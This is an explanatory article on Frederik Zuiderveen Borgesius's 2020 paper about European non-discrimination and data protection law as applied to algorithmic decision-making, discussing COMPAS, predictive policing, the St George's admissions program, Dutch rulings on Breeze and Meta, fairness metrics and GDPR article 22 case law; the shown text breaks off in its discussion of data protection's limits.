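# Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius's "Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence" (2020)

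## The article and the problem it addresses

*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2020) is an article by Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, professor of law and information technology at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. *The International Journal of Human Rights* published it in March 2020 (volume 24, issue 10, pages 1572 to 1593), and a copy has been on the preprint server arXiv since October 2025. It is about what European law can do for people whom a computer program disadvantages because of, say, their ethnicity or sex, when they apply for a loan or a job or when the police decide where to patrol.

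The article grew out of *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018), a study Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote at the request of the anti-discrimination department of the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation in Strasbourg. The study, which he called a quick scan, addressed four questions and included advice for organisations that use AI and for equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. The article reuses some of the study's text and narrows the inquiry to two questions. The first is which legal protection against algorithmic discrimination exists in Europe and where it falls short. The second is how lawmakers could improve it.

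Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that the law already forbids much algorithmic discrimination, mainly by banning practices that look neutral but disadvantage one group more than others. Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), could also help. Both kinds of law have severe weaknesses in practice, partly because victims can rarely see how an algorithm treated other people. He therefore wants better enforcement of the existing rules and, where gaps remain, new rules for each sector, because he thinks the uses of algorithms are too varied for one general law.

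The article covers only the rules that apply across Europe and leaves out national law. That is a real limitation, because someone who wants to challenge a bank or an employer will usually do so in a national court, under a national statute. The article is still broader than the few earlier papers on algorithms and European non-discrimination law, which concentrated on the European Union, because Zuiderveen Borgesius also covers the European Convention on Human Rights.

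### European law and its terms

The Convention and EU law are separate legal systems, though their similar names and overlapping memberships can confuse newcomers. The Convention is a 1950 treaty that binds the member states of the Council of Europe. The number of member states given in the article is 47, but the Council of Europe now lists 46 because it has excluded Russia. Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention six months after its exclusion, on 16 September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Russia ceases to be party to the European Convention on Human Rights* (2022).

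Anyone who believes that a member state has violated her Convention rights can take that state to the European Court of Human Rights, and the Court's judgment binds the state. Article 14 of the Convention forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of those rights on grounds such as sex, race, religion "or other status". The Convention applies to companies only indirectly. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2022) explain in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* that an applicant can bring a complaint against the state for failing to protect her from a company's actions.

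The European Union's 27 member states all belong to the Council of Europe too, but the EU has its own court, in Luxembourg, and its own Charter of Fundamental Rights. Most of its detailed non-discrimination law is in directives, which each member state must turn into national law. One directive covers racial and ethnic origin, another covers equal treatment in employment, and two more cover equality between women and men. Employers and sellers of goods and services must obey the resulting rules, so EU law applies more directly to a bank's credit software than the Convention does. However, the directives harmonise only part of non-discrimination law.

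Both systems use much the same concepts. The law forbids disadvantaging people because of certain characteristics, such as ethnicity or sex, which are called protected grounds. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected ground, as when an employer refuses to hire women. Indirect discrimination means using a practice that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. Software that rejects a disproportionate number of job applicants of one ethnicity could be indirect discrimination, even if the employer meant no harm. American lawyers call direct discrimination disparate treatment and indirect discrimination disparate impact.

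A proxy is neutral-looking data that correlates with a protected ground. For example, a postcode can be a proxy for ethnic origin if most of its residents have the same ethnic origin. The article uses the neutral word "differentiation" for distinctions in general, lawful or not. A bank differentiates when it lends only to people with steady incomes.

Algorithmic decision-making means deciding about people wholly or partly on the output of a computer program. Programmers may have written the program's rules by hand, or the program may have derived them from data, which is machine learning. The article treats the two together. It also treats partly automated decisions as about as risky as fully automated ones, because people tend to follow a computer's advice or use it to avoid responsibility. *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by the American non-profit newsroom ProPublica, describes an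 example. In 2013, a Wisconsin judge overturned a plea deal for a man who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, after seeing that software rated him a high risk for future violence. The prosecutor had recommended a year in county jail, but the judge imposed two years in state prison. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that originally if he had not had the score.

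### How an algorithm comes to discriminate

A program can disadvantage an ethnic group without holding any data on ethnicity. The 2018 study, following the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, sets out how this happens. Some of the ways arise from how an organisation frames the task. Suppose a company wants software to find good employees and defines them as people who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, this definition counts against them, however well they do the job. The choice of input data can have a similar effect. An American employer who looks for graduates of famous, expensive universities will miss groups whose members rarely study there.

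Proxies are harder to deal with. In the study's example, a bank trains a system on twenty years of loans, with no information about skin colour, and the system learns that people in a certain postcode often default. If the postcode correlates with racial origin, refusing loans there harms people of that origin. But the postcode may also predict default, so removing it could make the bank's predictions less accurate. Tim Brennan, who co-founded the company behind the risk scores that ProPublica investigated, made a similar point to ProPublica about poverty and joblessness, which correlate with race. He said that if they are left out, "accuracy goes down".

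Training data can also be biased, either because they contain people's prejudiced decisions or because they were collected unevenly. And an organisation can discriminate on purpose, using a proxy to hide it. The article omits most of this list and uses cases to make its argument.

### Risk scores and predictive policing

The paper's best-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial program used in parts of the United States to predict whether defendants will offend again. The company Northpointe based COMPAS scores on 137 questions, none of them about race, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records.

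ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the test that made COMPAS notorious. The journalists obtained the 2013 and 2014 scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, matched them to public criminal records and looked for new arrests within two years. They counted every score above 4 on the ten-point scale as "higher risk". They had the full two years of records for 7,214 people.

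The article repeats the main findings that COMPAS correctly predicts reoffending 61% of the time, and that black defendants are almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label and then not reoffend. The 61% is the share of people with a higher-risk label who were later arrested again. Calculated from the same data, the program put about 65% of all 7,214 defendants in the right category, high or low.

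| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk label, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk label, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk label | 63% | 59% |

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company bases its defence on the last row of the table, which shows that defendants with a higher-risk label had roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever their group, so a judge could read the label the same way for everyone.

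Both sides had their figures right, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with a short piece of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends. Let PPV be the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

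The formula follows from counting. Among N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For each correct flag, there are on average (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

In an imaginary example, 60% of the people a score flags in each of two groups reoffend, and the score misses 35% of the reoffenders in each group. If 51% of one group and 39% of the other reoffend, the score will wrongly flag about 45% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and about 28% in the second. If the reoffending rates stay the same and flagged people remain equally likely to reoffend in both groups, the gap can be closed only by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other, or by predicting perfectly.

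The remaining dispute is over which kind of equality matters. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Chouldechova notes that where a high-risk label brings a stricter penalty, a group with more false positives bears more of the penalties that its members' later conduct did not warrant. She adds that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

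The 2018 study described this dispute in a paragraph that the technology law scholar Michael Veale largely wrote. The 2020 article omits that paragraph and keeps only a footnote to a *Washington Post* piece that questioned the charge of bias, so someone who reads only the article gets ProPublica's side. The omission matters less for the article's legal argument than it might seem, because an inquiry into indirect discrimination starts with unequal effects, and the accused party can still try to justify them.

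Another problem with the COMPAS data is that ProPublica measured new arrests, not new crimes. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% and 39% figures are skewed, and a score that closely matches them can still be misleading about conduct.

Predictive policing, in which police use statistics to forecast where crime will occur or who will commit it, has the same problem, and its predictions can also shape the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius asks the reader to imagine a neighbourhood with many immigrants and an average level of crime. The police pay it extra attention and so register more crime there than elsewhere. The records then make the neighbourhood look like a high-crime area, so the police send even more officers, who register still more crime.

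Suppose, to illustrate the loop with invented numbers, that two neighbourhoods have equal crime, 60% of patrols go to the first, and officers record crime in proportion to their presence. The first neighbourhood then supplies 60% of the records. If the police divide next year's patrols in line with the records, the original skew persists, and the records appear to justify it. If they instead send extra patrols to whichever area ranks highest, the first neighbourhood's share of patrols might rise to 70%, its share of records would rise too, and the skew would grow every year. The police cannot tell from the records that crime was equal, because they learn little about the places they do not watch. The article's example is also hypothetical, so it shows how the loop can arise but not how often it occurs in actual police forces.

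### The London medical school

The oldest case in the article dates from the 1980s, when a British medical school used a computer program to help select students. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background. Zuiderveen Borgesius attributes this to biased training data. In his account, the program learned from earlier admission files which characteristics were associated with being accepted, and so reproduced the prejudice of the people who had made those decisions.

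Two years later, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Janneke Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law at Utrecht University, gave a different account of the case. They quote the Commission for Racial Equality, the British public body that investigated the school, St George's Hospital Medical School in London. According to the Commission, a member of staff observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted his program to mimic them. To match their decisions, he himself gave negative weightings to being female and to being non-Caucasian, rather than having the program learn them from a data set.

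The later version deserves more trust because it draws on the investigators' own report and fits other accounts. According to the AI Incident Database, the programmer, a Dr Franglen, wanted to reduce the work of choosing candidates for interview, and people also hoped the program would remove inconsistencies between selectors. Two senior lecturers at the school alerted the Commission in December 1986. Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* reports that the school introduced the program only after its results showed a 90 to 95% correlation with the traditional procedure. The school said it did not know that the program contained a racial element.

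As corrected, the case fits the definition of direct discrimination, since subtracting points from an applicant for being a woman treats her worse because of her sex. A system that had picked up a proxy for sex from old files would more naturally raise the question of indirect discrimination. St George's still shows that a program built to imitate biased people will reproduce their bias, but it is a poor example of machine learning. The 2018 study includes a better example, a system for screening job applicants that Amazon reportedly stopped using after it had learned from historical data to prefer men for technical posts.

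Sometimes nobody can tell where the bias came from. The article describes an experiment in which researchers simulated internet users, declared some male and others female, and recorded the advertisements Google showed them. The simulated men more often saw advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could not determine whether Google, the advertisers or the behaviour of other users caused the difference. A real woman who was not shown these advertisements would not have known that she was missing them.

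### Human decisions as the comparison

Humans discriminate too, and an algorithm may still do better than they do, so Zuiderveen Borgesius does not conclude from these problems that people should go back to deciding unaided. How good a program looks depends largely on whether it is compared with an ideal world without discrimination or with the officials or recruiters it would replace. ProPublica's figures, for instance, include no comparison with the decisions that Broward County's judges would have made without the scores.

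Algorithms can also reveal discrimination. The article gives the hypothetical example of a system that detects gender stereotypes in a collection of stock photographs, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed. St George's would have been a real example. The selectors there had applied their preference one applicant at a time, and the program turned it into weightings that the Commission could find and quote.

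## How the ban on indirect discrimination applies to an algorithm

The idea behind this ban came from the United States. In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not use a practice that in effect excluded black workers, even unintentionally, unless it was related to job performance. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025), also by Zuiderveen Borgesius, explains that American case law then influenced European law. The EU's Court of Justice took up the concept in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), about a German department store that kept part-time workers out of its pension scheme. The store's rule did not mention sex, but such a rule works against women if far more women than men work part-time.

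### The steps of the test

Under article 2(2)(b) of the EU's Racial Equality Directive (2000), indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". But the practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by "appropriate and necessary" means. EU directives on sex discrimination and on employment use similar definitions, and the European Court of Human Rights applies much the same test to states.

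A claimant starts by pointing to a neutral practice, such as a program that scores all loan applicants by the same rules and has no data on their ethnicity. She must then show that it disproportionately affects a protected group. EU law does not say how large the effect must be. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, found that the Court of Justice does not use statistics consistently. In *Kalliri*, a minimum height of 1.70 metres for the police was enough, because it disadvantaged far more women than men. In *Seymour-Smith*, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women had been in their jobs long enough to claim compensation for dismissal, and the Court thought this gap did not look considerable.

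A claimant needs only a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence for a court to presume discrimination. The accused party must then disprove or justify it. *D.H. and Others v Czech Republic* (2007) concerned Roma children whom the authorities had disproportionately placed in special schools for pupils with learning difficulties. The European Court of Human Rights accepted statistics as prima facie evidence of discrimination, and the Czech government failed to justify the difference. In EU law, a claimant can also raise a reasonable suspicion without statistics, according to Weerts and colleagues.

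The last step is objective justification. The Strasbourg court set out its version of this test in *Biao v Denmark* (2016). Danish law made it easier for people who had been citizens for at least 28 years to bring a foreign spouse to the country, which in practice favoured citizens of Danish ethnic origin. The court ruled against Denmark, explaining that a measure is unjustified if it has no legitimate aim, or if there is no "reasonable relationship of proportionality" between the aim and the means.

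The judgment in *Biao* also confirms that indirect discrimination "does not necessarily require a discriminatory intent". Zuiderveen Borgesius stresses this point because it means that an organisation cannot escape the ban by proving that it meant no harm. A program has no motives, and the people who built it may not know that it disadvantages anyone. If the law required intent, a bank whose system had picked up a proxy for sex would have a complete defence. Because the test is based on effects, a court can also assess a system whose inner workings nobody can explain.

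### A bank that approves fewer women

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan on a bank's website (the numbers are invented). The bank's system has no data on applicants' sex. It approves 600 of the men (60%) and 300 of the women (30%).

Chance is a very unlikely explanation. If men and women had the same underlying chance of approval, 45%, the standard error of the gap between the two groups would be

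√(0.45 × 0.55 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 percentage points. A gap of more than about 4.4 points would then arise only about one time in twenty, and the actual gap is 30 points. It is also much larger than the gap of 8.5 points in *Seymour-Smith*. A claimant with these figures would probably have a prima facie case, and she would not need to show that anyone at the bank intended the result.

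The bank could dispute the figures, for example by showing that they leave out some of its customers. More likely, it would try to justify the system. Its legitimate aim would be to avoid loans that customers cannot repay, and it would argue that the system is appropriate because it predicts defaults accurately. Showing that the system is necessary would be hardest. According to Weerts and colleagues, one fairly firm rule is that an organisation must use a less discriminatory alternative if one would achieve the same aim. If an expert showed that another model would approve 450 women with no more defaults, the bank would struggle to defend the old one.

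A court should also be careful about the bank's claim of accuracy. The bank knows who repaid only among the people to whom it lent money, so its records cannot show how many of the 700 refused women would have repaid. Weerts and colleagues add that a model that does well on test data can do worse in use, for instance because the customers differ or circumstances change.

A woman whom the bank refuses sees only her own refusal, not the other 1,999 decisions, and she may not know that a program made the decision. Even with the full figures, she could not tell whether her sex had made a difference in her case, because the bank would still have refused 400 women if it had approved women at the same rate as men. The law lets her rely on the pattern for the whole group, but the bank has the data she would need to show it.

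### Why the ban is hard to enforce

Zuiderveen Borgesius identifies the first serious weakness of non-discrimination law as the fact that discrimination by algorithms can remain hidden from the victim and even from the organisation. Most people lack the expertise to understand these systems, and even the experts who built one may not know how it will behave with new data. Trade secrets or state secrets can block access to information. Organisations often have no record of their customers' ethnicity, partly because data protection law restricts the use of such data, so they cannot calculate the approval rates for each ethnic group that a court would want to compare.

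Weerts and colleagues point out that victims can often recognise discrimination by a human from the person's behaviour or from having experienced such treatment before. Algorithms usually give no such signs. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities wrongly accused parents of fraud for a decade, with the help of a risk model that used Dutch citizenship as a factor. Parents who asked for their files received many pages of blacked-out text.

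Under the case law of the Court of Justice, an organisation's lack of transparency can count towards the evidence that shifts the burden of proof. Published research can also help the person complaining. In 2022, a Dutch student complained that the face recognition in her university's exam software often failed to recognise her, apparently because of her dark skin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, held in an interim decision that her experience, together with research on how such software performs for different groups, was enough for a prima facie case. In October 2023, it concluded that the university had rebutted the presumption of discrimination. This student could see the software failing, but someone whose loan application is rejected has much less reason to suspect the software and may never think of complaining, in which case shifting the burden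 of proof does not help.

The other weakness Zuiderveen Borgesius identifies is the open-ended test for justification. Whether a practice is proportionate depends on all the circumstances, so it is often unclear in advance whether it is lawful. There are few judgments to go by, and they concern very different practices. Weerts and colleagues cite a prediction that indirect discrimination by machine learning will pass the proportionality test in most scenarios. If that is right, victims will often lose even when they can prove that a practice disadvantages their group.

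### The Breeze and Meta decisions

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has since applied the ban to two commercial algorithms. People can complain to the Institute about discrimination, and companies can ask it to assess their own practices. Its opinions resemble court judgments but are not legally binding.

Breeze, a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 monthly active users, asked for such an assessment of itself. It shows each user only a handful of profiles a day, so its matching algorithm largely determines whom people can meet. According to *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), the company became suspicious because some users said in a survey that they saw too little ethnic diversity in their suggested matches, and because its own check suggested that the app was less likely to show dark-skinned users.

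Breeze could not measure the effect properly because it does not ask users about their ethnicity. It reasoned that its algorithm would show dark-skinned people less often, because the algorithm favours profiles that are likely to lead to a match, most users are light-skinned, and people often prefer to date within their own ethnic group. In September 2023, the Institute accepted this reasoning without citing any supporting research, and found indirect discrimination. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius did find studies of online dating that make the explanation plausible.

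The Institute told Breeze that it had to prevent the effect, and that doing so would not count as positive discrimination. Breeze had not tried to justify the algorithm, so the Institute did not examine whether it could, and never decided whether the discrimination was illegal. In an earlier draft, *Mitigating Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps* (2024), the same two scholars outline a possible defence. Helping users find a match is plausibly a legitimate aim, and Breeze could probably show that its algorithm produces more matches than random suggestions would. The dispute would be about whether another workable algorithm would harm dark-skinned users less. They think Breeze might well succeed. The open-ended test therefore left the outcome uncertain, even though the company had volunteered everything it knew.

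In the Meta case, the evidence came from the campaign group Global Witness, which bought advertisements on Facebook for real jobs and checked who saw them. In the Netherlands it ran nine gender-neutral advertisements between 22 March and 23 April 2023, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch organization accuses Facebook of gender discrimination in job vacancy ads* (2023). Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that the group asked only that Facebook show them to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. From those adults, Facebook's algorithm selected people who were likely to click.

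Journalists and lawyers most often repeat that men made up 90.9% of the audience for mechanic job advertisements and women 78.6% of the audience for preschool teacher advertisements. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* gives both figures but names only France and the Netherlands, which could mislead readers. An account credited to Global Witness on the British site Ekklesia shows that the figures combine results from France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. In the Netherlands alone, women made up 97% of those who saw an advertisement for a receptionist, and men made up 79% of those who saw one for a chef. These figures are better evidence for a Dutch case. They also rule out the simple explanation that Facebook has more users of one sex, because one audience was mostly women and the other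 mostly men.

Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann took the results to the Institute, which ruled against Meta, Facebook's owner, in opinion 2025-17 of 18 February 2025. The complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, summarises the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. The research created a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta must monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes, and counteract them.

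The burden of proof worked here as lawmakers intended. The complainants did not have to explain the algorithm, and Meta lost because it could not show that the algorithm was lawful. But the complainants' method depends on being able to test the algorithm from outside. Anyone can buy a Facebook advertisement and see a breakdown of its audience, but outsiders cannot easily send a bank a thousand realistic loan applications. The complainants were also organisations with the money and skill to run a study, and a woman who never saw the advertisement for a chef could not have produced this evidence.

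The opinion does not force Meta to change anything. Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that experts think a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the dispute went further. On 10 October 2025, France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's system. Meta rejected that ruling (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

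### When a proxy amounts to direct discrimination

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers are too quick to treat algorithmic discrimination as indirect. The classification matters because organisations can justify indirect discrimination on many grounds, but direct discrimination only under a few narrow exceptions. Direct discrimination in EU law does not require intent, unlike disparate treatment, its American counterpart.

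Amazon's abandoned recruitment tool marked down applicants who had attended an all-women's college. Weerts and colleagues, drawing on Adams-Prassl and others, doubt that such a criterion is "apparently neutral". They compare it with *Dekker*, in which the Court of Justice treated a disadvantage because of pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, since pregnancy is inseparable from sex. If the imaginary bank's system marked women down for a past maternity leave, a court might follow *Dekker*, and the bank could no longer defend itself by showing that its predictions were accurate. If the system marked down part-time workers, the case would look more like *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, and the bank could try to justify the criterion.

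The main difficulty with the argument is that the Court has not applied the idea of an inseparable link very widely. In *Jyske Finans*, a lender made extra identity checks on EU citizens born outside the EU. The Court did not consider country of birth inseparable from ethnic origin, so it found no direct discrimination. A postcode is usually an even weaker proxy, and a machine-learning system may combine hundreds of weak proxies.

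The result can also depend on which groups the Court compares. Suppose an employer bans all visible religious clothing. If the Court compares religious staff with non-religious staff, the ban disadvantages only some of the religious staff, which suggests indirect discrimination. But if it compares people whose religion requires such clothing with everyone else, the ban disadvantages only the first group, and direct discrimination becomes easier to argue. Critics have faulted the Court for treating such dress codes as neutral.

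The two Dutch decisions are open to the same criticism. The Institute ruled out direct discrimination by Breeze because the algorithm had no data on ethnicity or skin colour, but the algorithm did use the text of people's profiles, which might contain something closely tied to ethnicity. In the Meta case, the Institute called the discrimination indirect even though Meta acknowledged, as Dotto reports, that data on users' gender can be part of its algorithm.

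Adams-Prassl and his co-authors therefore have a good point about some systems, and for those systems European law is stricter than Zuiderveen Borgesius suggests. But their argument does little for people who cannot detect discrimination. Those people may even need more information to use it, since outcome figures can show a disadvantage but not which proxy caused it.

### Why a fairness metric cannot replace the test

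A developer might hope to avoid this uncertainty by using a fairness metric, a formula that measures how differently a system treats groups. Computer scientists have proposed many such metrics. The simplest, demographic parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions for each group. The imaginary bank fails it because its rates are 60% and 30%.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell argue in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) that EU non-discrimination law depends too much on context for a program to apply it, but they propose a metric that fits the Court's approach relatively well. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe a version called conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates between groups only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as income. Suppose the bank's invented figures break down as follows.

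| Applicants | Men approved | Women approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 70% for both |
| Lower income | 40 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 20% for both |
| All | 600 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 | 60% for men, 30% for women |

The bank now passes, because men and women with similar incomes have the same chance of a loan. This helps its defence, but someone still has to judge whether income is an acceptable reason for the difference, which the formula cannot establish. A court could also ask whether the bank gives income more weight than it needs to. Adding conditions makes the metric less reliable, because fewer applicants are left in each group. If the bank compared applicants by sex, five income bands, five loan sizes and four types of job, its 2,000 applicants would fall into 200 groups of ten on average.

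Weerts and colleagues give another reason why no single value can mark the legal limit. In *YS v NK*, a man challenged an austerity law that cut certain large pensions and mainly affected men. The Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, thought this effect merely reflected men's existing economic advantage. She considered that the law needed less justification because it did not make inequality between the sexes worse. By this reasoning, a gap that disadvantages women could be harder to justify than an equally large gap that disadvantages men. Weerts and colleagues add that the Court does not always follow this approach, so a developer cannot simply build it into a formula.

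Metrics are still useful as evidence, and a company needs them if it wants to reduce discrimination. A regulator can also agree on a target with a company. To settle an American case about housing advertisements, Meta promised to make the audience that sees an advertisement match the wider audience eligible to see it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the system monitors the audience by gender and race, and later also by age, and adjusts Meta's bids for advertising space when the two audiences diverge. Meta therefore has a clear target, and compliance is easy to check. Meta's duty to monitor and counteract stereotypes, as described by the Dutch Institute, is more flexible, but Meta has to work out how much imbalance is too much.

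## Data protection law and the proposals for inspecting algorithms

Victims can rarely see the pattern that a discrimination claim depends on. Zuiderveen Borgesius turns to data protection law partly because it gives organisations duties before anyone complains. The law applies whenever an organisation uses personal data, meaning data about an identifiable person, so it covers most programs that make decisions about people. The organisation must use the data fairly and openly, and only for purposes compatible with those it specified in advance.

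Organisations have to explain how they use personal data, for instance in a privacy notice. Most people ignore these notices, but a journalist, researcher or regulator may learn from one that a company uses an algorithm. If a practice is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the GDPR also requires a data protection impact assessment, in which the organisation analyses the risks and works out how to reduce them. The GDPR presumes a high risk when fully automated decisions seriously affect people, and the organisation must consider discrimination in its assessment. A bank therefore has to examine whether its loan software could disadvantage an ethnic group, though the GDPR does not require it to publish its findings.

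Under the GDPR, each member state must also have an independent data protection authority, which can enter an organisation's premises and order access to its computers. The authority could in principle examine all of a bank's loan decisions.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius breaks the rule into four conditions. It applies to (1) a decision that is (2) based solely on (3) automated data processing and (4) has legal or similarly significant effects. A decision about someone's pension payments has legal effects, and a bank's refusal of credit has similarly significant effects.

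The word "solely" excludes many decisions from article 22. If a bank employee refuses a loan on a program's recommendation, the article arguably does not apply. Guidelines by Europe's data protection authorities close the most obvious loophole by not counting a superficial check by an employee as human involvement.

An organisation may still make such decisions if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or if a law authorises it and provides safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions, she can give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. These rights may help correct an obvious mistake, but an employee who reviews one file alongside the system's score is unlikely to notice that the system disadvantages a whole group.

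The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's revised data protection treaty, gives people a wider right to ask for the reasoning behind any data processing whose results an organisation applies to them, whether or not the effects are significant. A customer could therefore also ask for reasons when an employee refused them because of a score. But the revised treaty takes effect only after 38 countries ratify it, and too few had done so when the article appeared.

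### The Court's rulings on credit scores

In 2020, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius thought it too early to judge article 22, since courts had hardly ever applied its predecessor. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) has since ruled on both the right to an explanation and article 22.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, gave it a negative assessment of her. When she asked about her score, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weightings as trade secrets. It also said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

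The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether someone gets credit. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan if the score was too low. The CJEU reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. Under that reading, the agency would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also confirmed that article 22 is a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

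The ruling brings some partly automated decisions within article 22, but it does not settle how heavily a bank must rely on a score for the article to apply. The score clearly determines the outcome if the bank refuses 98% of low-scoring applicants, but less obviously if it refuses 60% of them after an employee has looked at their payslips and savings. The case also involved two companies, so a court might take a different view of a bank that calculates its own scores and has an employee make the final decision.

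In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, had found her insufficiently creditworthy. According to the Austrian court, the information the agency later gave her suggested the opposite.

The CJEU held that she had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the system worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell her how different data about her would have changed the result. If the agency claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

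Such an explanation could help someone who suspects discrimination. If a woman learns that a lender would have accepted her at a different address, she has reason to ask whether the address is a proxy. But she still does not know how the lender treats other people. To check the agency's explanation, an expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the disputed score. Similar lists that included people's sex or ethnicity would be much better evidence of discrimination than an explanation of one score.

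Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, adds a right to an explanation of some decisions that involve "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit. If an organisation uses such a system's output to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, the affected person can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right also covers decisions that are not fully automated, such as those made by a bank employee who follows a system's recommendation.

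### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending article 22 and other parts of the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Member states resisted some of the changes. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the proposed restructuring of article 22.

A May 2026 draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents member states' governments and is not the Council of Europe, would still loosen the contract exception. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for banks to justify automated loan decisions, though they would still have to offer human review.

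The Commission also wanted to stop people from requesting their data for purposes other than data protection, which could have hurt people looking for evidence of discrimination. The Council of the EU deleted that wording in the May draft, but organisations could still refuse a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A company facing a discrimination claim might try to interpret that phrase broadly.

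The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks between the institutions can start once the European Parliament has agreed its own. Divisions within the Parliament's largest group, the European People's Party, have already paused its work once, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. For now, article 22 remains as the Court interpreted it.

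### The limits of data protection law

Zuiderveen Borgesius identifies five limits, starting with weak enforcement. Many organisations had not taken data protection law seriously, and the authorities had too much work and often could not impose serious sanctions. The GDPR gave the authorities stronger powers, but he thought it was too early to judge their effect. The Austrian case suggests that enforcement can still be very slow. A court ruled in the customer's favour in October 2019, but more than five years later she was still in court over what the agency had to tell her.

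Data protection law covers only personal data. A model that predicts what share of people with certain characteristics will pay late is not about any identifiable person, so the law does not apply to the model. The law does apply once a bank uses the model to assess someone.

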